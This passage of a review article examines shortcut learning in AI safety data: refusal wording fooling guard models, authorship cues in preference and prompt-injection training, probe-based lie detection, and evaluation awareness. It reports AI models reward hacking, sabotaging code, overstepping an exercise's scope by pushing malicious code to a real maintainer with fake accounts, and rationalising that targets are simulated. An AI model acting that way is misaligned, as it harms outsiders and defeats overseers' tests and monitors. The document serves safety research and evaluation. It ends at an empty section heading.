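The guards with the most one-sided training data failed most often, as expected if the data caused the shortcut. But a comparison between model families can't prove that it did, because the families also differ in their starting models, sizes, labelling rules and training methods. Size seems to matter on its own, because the two GuardReasoner models have the same training data, yet the smaller one failed more often. In each of the three families with two sizes, the smaller model's failure rate was 6 to 7.5 points higher, averaged across two test sets and three positions for the added sentence.

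It is also unclear how the Aegis2 data would have protected the Nemotron guards. Ghosh and colleagues added varied safe responses to it, so a guard can't recognise every safe response by refusal wording. However, they added no harmful responses with refusal wording, so all the additions fit the rule that refusals are always harmless. The variety may have helped by giving the guards other ways to recognise safe responses. One of these could be another shortcut, the style of Gemma, which wrote the additions. A test that inserts refusals would not detect that shortcut.

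A guard might also inherit the association from the chat model it was built on. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 general chat models to judge which of two responses was safer. In one test, the two responses were identical except that one began with an apology and a refusal, so the right answer was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic version by a net 97 percentage points. Command R preferred the version without the apology by 49 points, and Command R Plus was almost neutral. When the judges compared responses from two different models, adding the apology to one model's responses changed its win rate by up to 15 points.

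These judges were general models rather than dedicated guards, so the bias may arise without training on a guard dataset. The judges also differed greatly from one another, so it is risky to attribute a difference between two guards to their guard data alone.

A retraining experiment could separate these explanations by training several guards from the same starting model with the same method. The first would train on unmodified WildGuardMix, the second on a version that also includes harmful responses with refusal wording, and the third on a version with more varied safe responses. A fourth would get the same number of additional ordinary examples, to control for the amount of data. If only the second and third improved, the content of the data would be the likely cause, and comparing those two would show which change mattered more. Testing the starting model as a judge before guard training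 would show how much of the bias it already had. Feng and colleagues did not retrain guards on rebalanced data.

### Removing the shortcut from a trained guard

Instead, they looked for the parts of each guard that produce the error and switched them off. They did this for seven guards, leaving out the two Nemotron models because their failure rates were already low. The method puts a gate on every attention head and on every neuron in the feed-forward layers, which process each token between the attention steps. It then learns which gates to close by minimising

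L = λ₁ · L_correct(M) + λ₂ · L_shortcut(1 − M) + γ · L_sparse

M is the set of components that stay on, and 1 − M is the set that will be switched off. The first term is small when the components in M reproduce the guard's correct verdicts. The second is small when the other components reproduce its mistaken ones. The third penalises switching off many components. The weights of the three terms are λ₁, λ₂ and γ. The guard's original parameters don't change during this process. For most guards, the researchers used 300 examples of the error and 150 ordinary responses.

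The average failure rate fell from 16.39% to 3.44% on the WildGuard test set and from 20.35% to 4.14% on the Aegis2 test set. The method learned only from refusals at the beginning of a response, but it also reduced the average failure rates for refusals in the middle and at the end. The same components therefore seem to contribute to the error in all three positions. The researchers tested the repaired guards with the same three refusal sentences used to find the components, so the results don't show how well the repair works for other wordings.

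Part of the improvement may also come from a general shift towards calling responses harmful. On the WildGuard test set, the average share of harmful responses the guards caught rose from 71.63% to 76.70%. Their average F1 score, which reflects both missed harmful responses and false alarms, hardly changed, so false alarms must have increased. For the smaller Llama Guard 3 model, the share of harmful verdicts that were correct, calculated from the reported scores, fell from about 70% to 56%. This shift can't explain every case, because the smaller Qwen3Guard model caught slightly fewer harmful responses after the repair, yet its failure rate fell from 8.87% to 0.35%.

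The repair also suggests that guards can recognise refusals without relying on them to judge harm. Five of the guards separately classify whether a response is a refusal, and their average F1 score for this on unmodified responses fell only from 87.06% to 86.58% after the repair. If both depended on exactly the same components, switching those off should have damaged refusal recognition too.

The separation is only partial, however. When Feng and colleagues switched off only neurons in WildGuard, it no longer failed on responses that began with a refusal, but its F1 score for harm fell from 75.85% to 41.56%. Switching off only attention heads preserved that score but left a failure rate of 16.01%. Switching off a combination of neurons and heads left a failure rate of 2.85%, with no loss in F1.

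### Authorship in preference data

Preference training can create a similar problem without any stock refusals. If one model writes all the preferred responses and another writes all the rejected ones, any difference in their styles predicts which response is preferred. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by retraining six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used the same 10,000 prompts each time and varied the source of the responses. The table shows the attack success rate on 100 harmful requests, averaged over the six models.

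| Preferred response | Rejected response | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-4o | Written by the model in training | 54% |
| Original response that human raters preferred | Original response that they rejected | 26% |
| Best-scoring response from a pool of 11 models | Worst-scoring response from the same pool | 22% |
| The model's own best-scoring response | The model's own worst-scoring response | 14% |

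A simple linear classifier could almost perfectly distinguish GPT-4o's responses from the model's own. During preference training on pairs of these responses, the loss fell nearly to zero within the first few steps. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model learned superficial differences in style instead of safety. This resembles gradient starvation.

But the first and last rows also differ in how the researchers chose the pairs. In the first, GPT-4o's response is always the preferred one, even if the model's own response is just as safe. In the last, a separate reward model scores the responses and selects the best and worst, so the pairs are more likely to differ in safety. The last two rows both use the reward model, so comparing them is fairer. Between those rows, using responses from several models instead of one raised the average attack success rate by only 8 points, from 14% to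 22%. Much of the 40-point gap between the first and last rows could therefore come from how the pairs were chosen.

Wang and colleagues also tried to identify the feature responsible, using a dataset that paired human-chosen responses with the model's own. Training on it gave an attack success rate of 51%. The rate was 49% after matching the average lengths of the two kinds of response, 60% after removing formatting marks, and 53% after matching relevance to the prompt. None of these features was clearly the main cause. Performance on general benchmarks was similar for all the data sources, so a developer who ran only those tests would not have noticed the problem.

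### Authorship in Meta-SecAlign

In Meta-SecAlign, Chen and colleagues compared three sources of training responses for Llama-3.3-70B, randomising the position of the injected instructions each time. The responses came from Llama itself, from GPT-5, or from the original dataset, where text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, had written the answers.

| Author of the training responses | AgentDojo utility | WASP utility | SEP attack success | InjecAgent attack success | AgentDojo attack success |
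|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence training | 59.8% | 62.2% | 99.7% | 53.8% | 14.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B itself | 84.5% | 59.5% | 4.0% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| text-davinci-003 | 15.5% | 48.6% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 57.7% | 59.5% | 36.2% | 28.5% | 7.7% |

Training on GPT-5's responses preserved nearly all of the undefended model's utility, unlike training on the older responses, but it let many more attacks succeed than training on Llama's own responses did. GPT-5 is a stronger model than Llama, so response quality can't explain the weaker security.

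Chen and colleagues propose that responses from another author push the model to learn a new style instead of the security rule. Within each version, however, the same author wrote both the preferred and rejected responses. The model can't use that author's general style to determine which one to prefer, so this is not the shortcut Wang and colleagues suggested.

Alternatively, preference training may have mainly lowered the probability of responses that Llama would never have written. Making a GPT-5 answer to an injected question less likely may do little to stop Llama from answering the question in its own words. The experiment shows that authorship affected the result in one model, but it doesn't test this explanation or identify a cue.

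### Probes trained on other models' text

Developers who monitor a model with probes have a similar problem. They rarely have enough examples of the model lying or causing harm, so they often train the probe on the model's activations as it reads text written by people or other models. But in use, the probe has to classify text that the model writes itself.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested how this mismatch affects lie-detecting probes. They trained probes on truthful and deceptive responses to the same prompts, written either by people and other models or by the monitored Llama model. They applied each probe to both kinds of response and set its threshold to catch a fixed share of the lies, so a poor match would cause more false alarms on truthful responses.

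Probes trained on other authors' text and applied to the model's own had the most false alarms. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they flagged more than half of the truthful responses at the strictest settings. Probes trained on the model's own text and applied to other authors' text also had many false alarms in the 70-billion-parameter model. The lowest rates came from training and testing on other authors' text, so a model's own text isn't always better for training a probe. The similarity between the training text and the text to be monitored mattered more. The other authors' responses were shorter than the model's own, so length could account for part of the effect.

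Subject matter and setting also matter. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on a different deception dataset and set them to catch 90% of lies, probes in Qwen models flagged more than 30% of truthful responses. Probes in Llama models transferred better but still had more false alarms than probes trained on the original dataset.

In some tasks, it makes little difference which model writes the training data. For *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) had four other models write training conversations for probes in Gemma-3-27B. Each probe learned to recognise high-stakes situations, recognise responses that could harm a person, or check whether a response followed the user's instruction. The table shows the probes' average AUC on existing datasets after training on 590 conversations. The last column shows how well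 a probe trained on one kind of generated conversation worked on the other kinds.

| Task | Lowest and highest AUC across the four authors | AUC on other kinds of generated conversation |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.93–0.95 | 0.98 |
| Harmful responses | 0.86–0.91 | 0.86 |
| Following instructions | 0.71–0.93 | 0.80 |

Changing the author hardly affected the high-stakes probes but had a large effect on the instruction probes. The number of examples a probe needed also varied much more with the task and the test dataset than with the author. These results are compatible with those of Hollinsworth and colleagues, because the test conversations came from existing datasets, not from Gemma. They show that probes can transfer from one outside author to another, but not that probes transfer to the monitored model's own responses.

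The harm probes also seem to have learned more than refusal wording. One of their test sets pairs harmful responses with stock refusals, so a probe could do well on it just by recognising refusals. Two others pair a response that recommends a harmful action with one that recommends a harmless action in the same dilemma. The probes scored at least as well on these, with average AUCs of 0.93 and 0.97, compared with 0.93 on the refusal set.

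Probes still performed worse when trained on generated text than on real text of the same kind. Those trained on real examples that matched the test data reached an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00, while those trained on matching generated examples levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96. Checkervarty found that adding more such generated examples did not close this gap.

Adding too many generated examples can make a probe worse. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) started with one to ten real spam emails and had GPT-4o mini write more. Doubling the number of spam examples this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but performance fell when they increased the number ten or twenty times. At twenty times, GPT-4o mini had written about 95% of the spam examples and none of the legitimate ones, so its style was almost enough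 to identify the label. Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes overfitted to that style. Some of the generated emails were also very similar to each other, and this lack of variety could have caused the decline instead.

Synthetic data can be more useful as a starting point than as a replacement for real examples. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), probes trained first on synthetic data and then on samples resembling real use did better than probes trained only on the realistic samples. The advantage shrank as the number of realistic samples grew, but remained with 256 of them.

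Training on a model's own responses doesn't guarantee that a detector will generalise. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected lies that open models told in 12 settings, such as pretending to be bad at chess or agreeing with a user's mistake. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to recognise their own lies. On the kinds of lie included in training, the AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95, but on other kinds it reached only 0.70 to 0.75.

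The detectors transferred best between settings that looked alike. Training on one task in which models denied having an ability helped with the chess task, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues infer that the detectors learned the surface form of each setting. Labeling errors could also explain some of the failures. It is often unclear whether a model playing a role is lying, and about a quarter of the labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed them. Combining several kinds of lie in the training data did not improve detection of kinds left out of it.

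## Artificial scenarios and behaviour under test

Hopkins and colleagues inferred that their lie detectors had learned the form of whole settings rather than a single telltale word or position. Safety training could affect chat models in the same way. Much of it uses short chat requests or invented dilemmas, such as a story in which an assistant could resist shutdown. A model may learn to behave well only in situations like these. It may also learn to recognise them as tests, which would make its behaviour in tests a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

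### Safe in conversation, unsafe in longer tasks

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of safety that depends on the setting. The researchers taught a pretrained model about reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the task properly, and then trained it on some of Anthropic's real coding environments. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways it had not been trained to, such as cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage code.

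The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts, using reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses people prefer. Afterwards, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks. Three remedies were each effective: making the safety training more diverse, preventing the cheating, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable.

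A developer who ran only the chat tests would have concluded that the safety training had worked. But the result does not show which cue the model relied on, because chat and agentic tasks differ in format, length, subject and kind of harm. The agentic tasks were also closer to the coding environments where the misbehaviour began. The misbehaviour may have been more firmly established there, and the chat training too weak to remove it, whether or not the model had learned a rule about chat. The success of more diverse training shows that the range of prompts matters, but a model could also respond to such training by learning to behave well in only a few more familiar situations.

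A similar gap appeared in a much more capable model in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had asked Claude Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network as an exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the test ran with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards, and the model acted outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

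Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this case for AISI with simulated tools. They took the summary of earlier work that the model relies on in long tasks and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When asked about the situation, Mythos 5 needed only about four additions to answer, more often than not, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. When allowed to continue, it carried on with the attack in all 25 runs, even with all 16 additions. It continued in three of 25 runs when the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack.

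Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may have generalised less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. This would fit the pattern in the coding experiment, but they had no detailed information about the training and could not test the explanation. A direct question also draws attention to the harm, which a model in the middle of a task may never consider. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their behaviour varied with the question. In situations where they attacked, six of the seven models in the main comparison often answered correctly when asked whether an attack would harm a real person. Only three showed a clear gap when asked just whether the maintainer was real.

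### How researchers measure awareness of a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test. Researchers can ask the model, search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or look for signs in its internal activations. The three methods can give very different answers. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite AISI's comparison of two Claude models:

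| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned a test unprompted | 11.0% | 2.3% |

A developer who counted only unprompted remarks would have concluded that awareness had fallen. But asking the model afterwards may prompt a suspicion that it did not have during the task.

Reading activations avoids both problems in principle. To test this, Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a special symbol in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from the model's earlier activations, using linear probes and two other techniques, but none did so reliably. They had built these tools on the original model, so the experiment also tested whether the tools would transfer to the newly trained one. The result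 is still a reason for caution about measuring awareness from activations.

Anthropic uses such measurements in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 means the internal evidence connects the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this threshold in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

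These figures don't show whether awareness made the choices safer or by how much. As cheema points out, the system card gives little or no estimate of either. Awareness could prompt a model to refuse something it would otherwise have done, or to go ahead because it thinks nobody can be hurt.

### Newer Claude models under test

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises to find out whether the July attack was an isolated case. Each exercise had an approved target and offered opportunities to attack somebody else. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main explanation in its reasoning when it did not.

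| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harm or scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harm or scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harm or scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harm or scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harm or scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

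GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but mostly because it expected the attack to fail, so its 0% rate is weak evidence of restraint. The rate for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because most of its runs reached the text length limit and ended early.

The difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 is still striking because Anthropic had described the two as roughly comparable in the alignment tests for Mythos 5's system card. In a report on four earlier incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that it had never tested a security exercise that showed mixed signs of being simulated and real and had no permitted solution. The earlier tests therefore missed this behaviour at least partly because they did not cover the situation, and they could have missed it even if the model had not recognised them as tests.

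The three Claude models released after Mythos 5 almost never attacked, but they also suspected much more often than Mythos 5 did that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs, although it identified the purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. Anthropic thought better alignment training might have contributed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

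Test recognition alone could explain the drop in attacks from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 only if the newer model recognised nearly every test. Mythos 5 attacked in 60% of runs, and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. If Mythos 5.1 never attacked when it recognised a test, and otherwise attacked as often as Mythos 5, it would have to recognise 99.5% of the tests. That is possible, since models don't voice every suspicion. If Mythos 5.1 also attacked less often when it suspected nothing, a much lower recognition rate would be enough.

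In Anthropic's own simulation of one of the earlier incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Under the same assumptions, if the newer models recognised only 62.5% of the tests, that would explain the whole difference. But they took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, so this kind of suspicion went along with worse behaviour.

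A model that thinks a network is fake may attack it because the attack seems harmless, while a model that thinks somebody is checking its conduct may hold back. Mythos 5 often claimed on poor grounds that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files in their projects. All the invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the model to continue. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model has said that the scene is a simulation.

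### OpenAI's recent models

GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of AISI's runs that its tool results were fabricated, yet it tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs. Believing that a scenario is artificial evidently doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The 32% figure is also hard to interpret, because the model might be more careful if it thought its actions had real effects.

Low rates of misbehaviour are also hard to interpret. The news site Transformer quotes Apollo, an outside tester of GPT-6 Astra, as concluding that the low rates in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, because the model often recognised the tests. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) a week after publishing it, to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training and how its honeypot test, which tempts a model to misbehave, related to the training. A test that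 shares its scenes with the training data can't expose a shortcut, just as an ordinary held-out split can't.

In the AISI runs, both suspicion and attacks increased from one OpenAI model to the next. In less than 10% of runs, GPT-5.5 stated that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and GPT-6 Astra did so far more often than either. The suspicion need not have caused the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that growing capability may partly explain the increase in attacks, since practical obstacles were mainly what held GPT-5.5 back and a more capable model can overcome more of them.

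### Three explanations for good behaviour in tests

A model that behaves well in an artificial scene may be responding to artifacts it learned from the synthetic scenes in its safety training. It may instead recognise tests from general knowledge and adjust its behaviour, or it may have improved for reasons unrelated to the test. These explanations can also combine. For example, a model might learn from training scenes what a test looks like, then use its general knowledge of how to behave in one.

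The evidence that training scenes cause this suspicion is mostly indirect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that in tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, suspicion was especially common in scenarios about resisting shutdown, working with high autonomy and discovering unethical information. Dilemmas invented for safety training often have such plots. But few ordinary users ask for anything similar, so a model could find these scenarios suspicious without having trained on them.

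*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews an experiment that comes closer to showing an effect of training data. Fine-tuning on synthetic documents about how evaluations are designed made models score as safer on safety benchmarks, but the models didn't mention being tested. Searching their reasoning for such remarks would therefore miss the effect. However, the documents taught facts about evaluations and didn't give examples of safe behaviour in invented scenes, so the experiment doesn't show that models learn accidental features of such scenes.

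More direct evidence indicates that models recognise tests without relying on safety scenes. The same review describes a large rise in stated awareness of being tested after reinforcement learning on capabilities, with no training against scheming (covertly pursuing a goal that the developer did not intend). It also reports that Claude Opus 4.6, after failing to find answers to two difficult research questions, inferred that it was being evaluated and identified the evaluation. In the study by Donnelly and colleagues, the original Qwen3.5-27B remarked that it was answering a test question on 44.5% of prompts from BBH, a reasoning benchmark, but on only 7.5% of prompts from real conversations. Neither BBH nor the benchmark that Claude Opus 4.6 identified contains moral dilemmas, although the models may have seen similar questions in training.

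Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, found signs that models suspected a test in 19% of hazardous episodes with a single exchange and 6% of those with step-by-step action. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others, but some hazards may have been more obvious, making the model both more suspicious and more careful. In one episode that involved pouring a liquid, a model noted that the scene was a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be correct, but it guessed that the evaluators wanted the task done and poured the liquid.

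Experiments that manipulate awareness avoid this ambiguity, but their results are mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites work in which changing a model's internal representation of a test altered its compliance with harmful requests. Donnelly and colleagues note that the effects varied in size and direction between models. They also cite a study in which adding or removing remarks about a test had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models.

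Anthropic found that adding more alignment environments to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning, the tendency to interpret evidence in favour of continuing a task. It measured this on a test held out from training. The result supports the view that training improved the newer models, and it agrees with the finding that more diverse safety training helped the model that had learned to cheat. However, the held-out test was also artificial, so the models may have recognised it as such.

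### Observations that would separate the explanations

The explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes the training scenes, the test or the setting. The table treats each as the only cause:

| Change | Artifacts of training scenes | General recognition of tests | Improvement for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the safety scenes in training with equally varied ones from another source | Good behaviour shifts to tests resembling the new scenes | Little change | Little change |
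| Remove a quirk of the training scenes from a test, leaving it just as recognisable as a test | Worse behaviour | No change | No change |
| Remove the signs of a test, leaving the quirk in place | No change | Worse behaviour | No change |
| Observe the model in real use, without the quirk or signs of a test | Worse behaviour | Worse behaviour | Good behaviour continues |

Suppose a developer's invented dilemmas always involve a fictional company and a warning emailed by its chief engineer. Moving the warning to a meeting note should not make the scene look much more or less like a test. If the model then behaves worse, it was probably relying on the email. Changing the company's name to a plausible real one would be less informative, because it also makes the scene more realistic. These comparisons use counterfactual pairs, but whole scenes are harder to match than single sentences.

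The AISI replays changed the evidence that the maintainer was real, which is different from changing the evidence that someone was evaluating the model's alignment. Opus 5.5 didn't attack in either the runs with no clarifications or the runs with all 16. This could reflect real improvement, but the model may also have recognised a test, since it often considered that possibility in its reasoning. A useful follow-up would compare runs of the same scenario with and without the signs of an alignment test, and check by several methods whether removing them reduced the model's suspicion.

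Only a developer can easily make the change to the training data. The amount of safety training would have to stay the same, because just deleting the scenes could make the model less safe under any of the explanations. Measuring awareness before and after the change would also show whether the scenes had taught the model to recognise tests. None of the AISI or Anthropic comparisons of newer Claude models isolates the training scenes in this way, so a shortcut learned from those scenes remains a hypothesis.

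Observing models in real use is the most direct way to check the other two explanations, but serious misbehaviour there may be too rare to measure. Models can also suspect a simulation when there isn't one. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for such suspicions in the company's internal traffic. The July incident was an accidental observation of this kind, because the model claimed that a real maintainer was part of the exercise.

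## Tests that separate harm recognition from cue use

Whole scenes are hard to test because they differ in many ways at once. A single cue is easier to isolate, and a developer can start looking for one before training. The first two steps below require only the training data, while the last two require the trained model.

| Step | Positive result | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Count features against labels | A feature appears with one label more often than chance allows | The data contain a correlation |
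| Train a classifier on the form alone | It beats guessing without seeing the query | Something other than the query predicts the label |
| Change the cue and keep the request | The response changes, and a control edit has less effect | The model uses the cue |
| Test on data from a new source | Performance falls | The model has learned something that doesn't carry over |

### Counting words in the data

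Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, give a statistic for the first step:

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of prompts that contain a given word, p is the share of those prompts with a given label, and p₀ is the expected share if the word carried no information about the label. The statistic is the difference between p and p₀ divided by the typical chance variation.

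Suppose a word appears in 200 training prompts, 130 of them labelled "refuse", and half of all prompts have that label. Then p is 0.65, the standard error is √(0.25/200), or about 0.035, and z is about 4.2. If the word were unrelated to the label, a z this high would occur about once in 90,000 tries.

However, the more words a developer tests, the more will look suspicious by chance. At the usual 1% significance level, that would be about 280 of the 28,000 words in SNLI, the inference dataset with telltale hypotheses. Gardner and colleagues tested all of these words, so they divided the 1% by the number of words, a step known as the Bonferroni correction, which raises the threshold for z to almost 5. The word in the example would miss that threshold, and would pass only in a vocabulary of about 900 words or fewer.

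The statistic also depends on n. A share of 65% gives a z of 1.3 in 20 prompts and 13.4 in 2,000, and in 20,000 prompts even a share of 52% passes the SNLI threshold. A high z therefore indicates that a correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but doesn't measure its strength. Weak correlations can still matter. In SNLI, the words most clearly tied to the neutral label were "for" and "to". When the researchers gave single words to a model trained on SNLI, the probability it assigned to the associated label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the 50 words with the highest z than for the 50 with the lowest. The effect may differ in full sentences, since a single word is an unusual input.

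Making more data with the same pipeline won't remove the correlation between a word and a label. Gardner and colleagues model a biased builder who discards a fraction r of the examples in which a word appears with one of two equally common labels. Among the remaining examples with that word, the expected share with the other label is 1/(2 − r), whatever the size of the dataset. If a safety filter rejected 46% of the harmless prompts containing "poison", about 65% of the remaining prompts with that word would be harmful.

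The same count works for opening words, query positions or the models that wrote the responses. *CKBP v2* (2023) reports an audit of a whole commonsense dataset that tested 3,852 words and flagged 83, after leaving out words that appeared fewer than 20 times. The creators judged these 83 words too infrequent to do much damage.

### Whether every correlation is spurious

Gardner and colleagues argue that in language understanding, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, which is a much stronger claim than the statistic requires. "Amazing" appears mostly in positive film reviews, but a competent reader also notices negation and sarcasm, so the word alone should not predict the label. By this standard, "bomb" should appear equally often in refused and answered prompts.

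Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this treats different kinds of correlation alike. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" in "the pizza was amazing" usually doesn't change the sentiment, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Eisenstein concludes that correlation with the label is necessary but not sufficient for a cue to be spurious, and that someone who knows the subject has to decide which correlations are a threat.

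*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) makes a similar distinction using two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the right label changes when the feature changes. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature produces the label. The opening word "share" from VLGuard should score close to zero on both. "Kill" is often necessary, because replacing it can make a threat harmless, but it is not sufficient, because it also appears in harmless requests, such as how to kill a Python process. A model should ignore "share" but has to interpret "kill" together with the words around it.

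Removing every correlation between single words and labels would not remove all shortcuts. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives an example with four training phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" are labelled negative. Each word appears once with each label, so z is zero for every word. A model can still memorise the pairs and misread "not very good". Balancing the pairs as well would still leave shortcuts in longer combinations of words, and balancing every combination would leave the model nothing to learn from.

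These objections are persuasive for safety data. Harmful requests probably mention weapons more often than harmless ones, so a dataset that balanced every word would misrepresent the requests a model receives. The z statistic is more useful for listing possible artifacts for a person to review.

### Near-duplicates

The formula for z assumes that the prompts are independent. If the 200 prompts in the example were 100 prompts with one near-copy each, they would provide only as much evidence as 100 prompts, and z would be 3.0. Templated data contains many near-copies, so a developer should look for them before trusting the word counts.

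In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) audited AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests that are widely used as tests and as seeds for newer datasets. They measured the similarity of every pair of requests in each set and counted a request as a duplicate if its similarity to at least one other met a chosen threshold. More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests were duplicates at a threshold of 0.95, and more than 11% were at 0.99. At a looser threshold of 0.85, about 89% of AdvBench's requests were duplicates, compared with just over 6% of an equally large sample of school maths problems. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates at that threshold, at 16%, compared with 3.5% for its maths sample.

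Golchin and Wetter work for Labelbox, a company that sells data services and could benefit if free datasets looked poor. Both datasets are public, so others can check the counts. The comparison with maths problems is less reliable, because short requests with the same opening may score as similar even when their content differs. This problem is greatest at the loose threshold and smallest at 0.99.

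If a developer randomly splits the requests in these two sets into training and test data, many test items will have near-copies in the training data, so the test results can be misleading. The duplicates can't be used to find a cue that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, because both sets contain only harmful requests.

### Training on the form alone

The second step uses a partial-input baseline, a classifier that sees only part of each example, like the hypothesis-only models for SNLI. The procedure in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) is to choose which part to keep, cut every training and test example down to it, train a new model from scratch, and test it. Most harmful requests are harmful because of the query, so with safety data a developer can delete the query and keep the rest.

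In the 1,000 invented prompts, harmful queries always follow the document and harmless ones always precede it. Suppose the documents themselves don't differ between the two groups. The developer replaces each query with a blank marker, trains a classifier on 800 prompts and tests it on the other 200. The classifier scores 100%, because every prompt with the blank at the end is labelled "refuse". After a colleague randomises the positions, the classifier scores about 50%.

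The marker is essential because simply deleting the queries would also delete the evidence of where they had been, and the classifier would then score about 50% even on the flawed data.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber stress that although a successful baseline reveals a pattern in a dataset, a failed one doesn't show that the dataset is free of them. They built a version of SNLI in which two code words, one in the premise and one in the hypothesis, revealed the label only in combination. The real dataset had a milder form of the problem. A hypothesis-only model scored 70.1%, and adding just the last noun of the premise raised that to 74.6%, although the noun looked useless to a human reader.

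Stitched data could contain such a pattern. Suppose a pipeline looks up a matching document for every harmful question but attaches a random document to every harmless one. Whether the document matches the question then predicts the label, and a test that deletes either text would miss this. To find the artifact, the developer would have to train a classifier on a measure of the match, such as the number of words the two texts share.

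A partial-input baseline can succeed even when the data is sound, because some documents may also accompany harmful questions more often in real use. Its success also doesn't show that a model given the full input relies on the pattern, so *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) uses counterfactuals to test for that.

### A cue that some models used and others ignored

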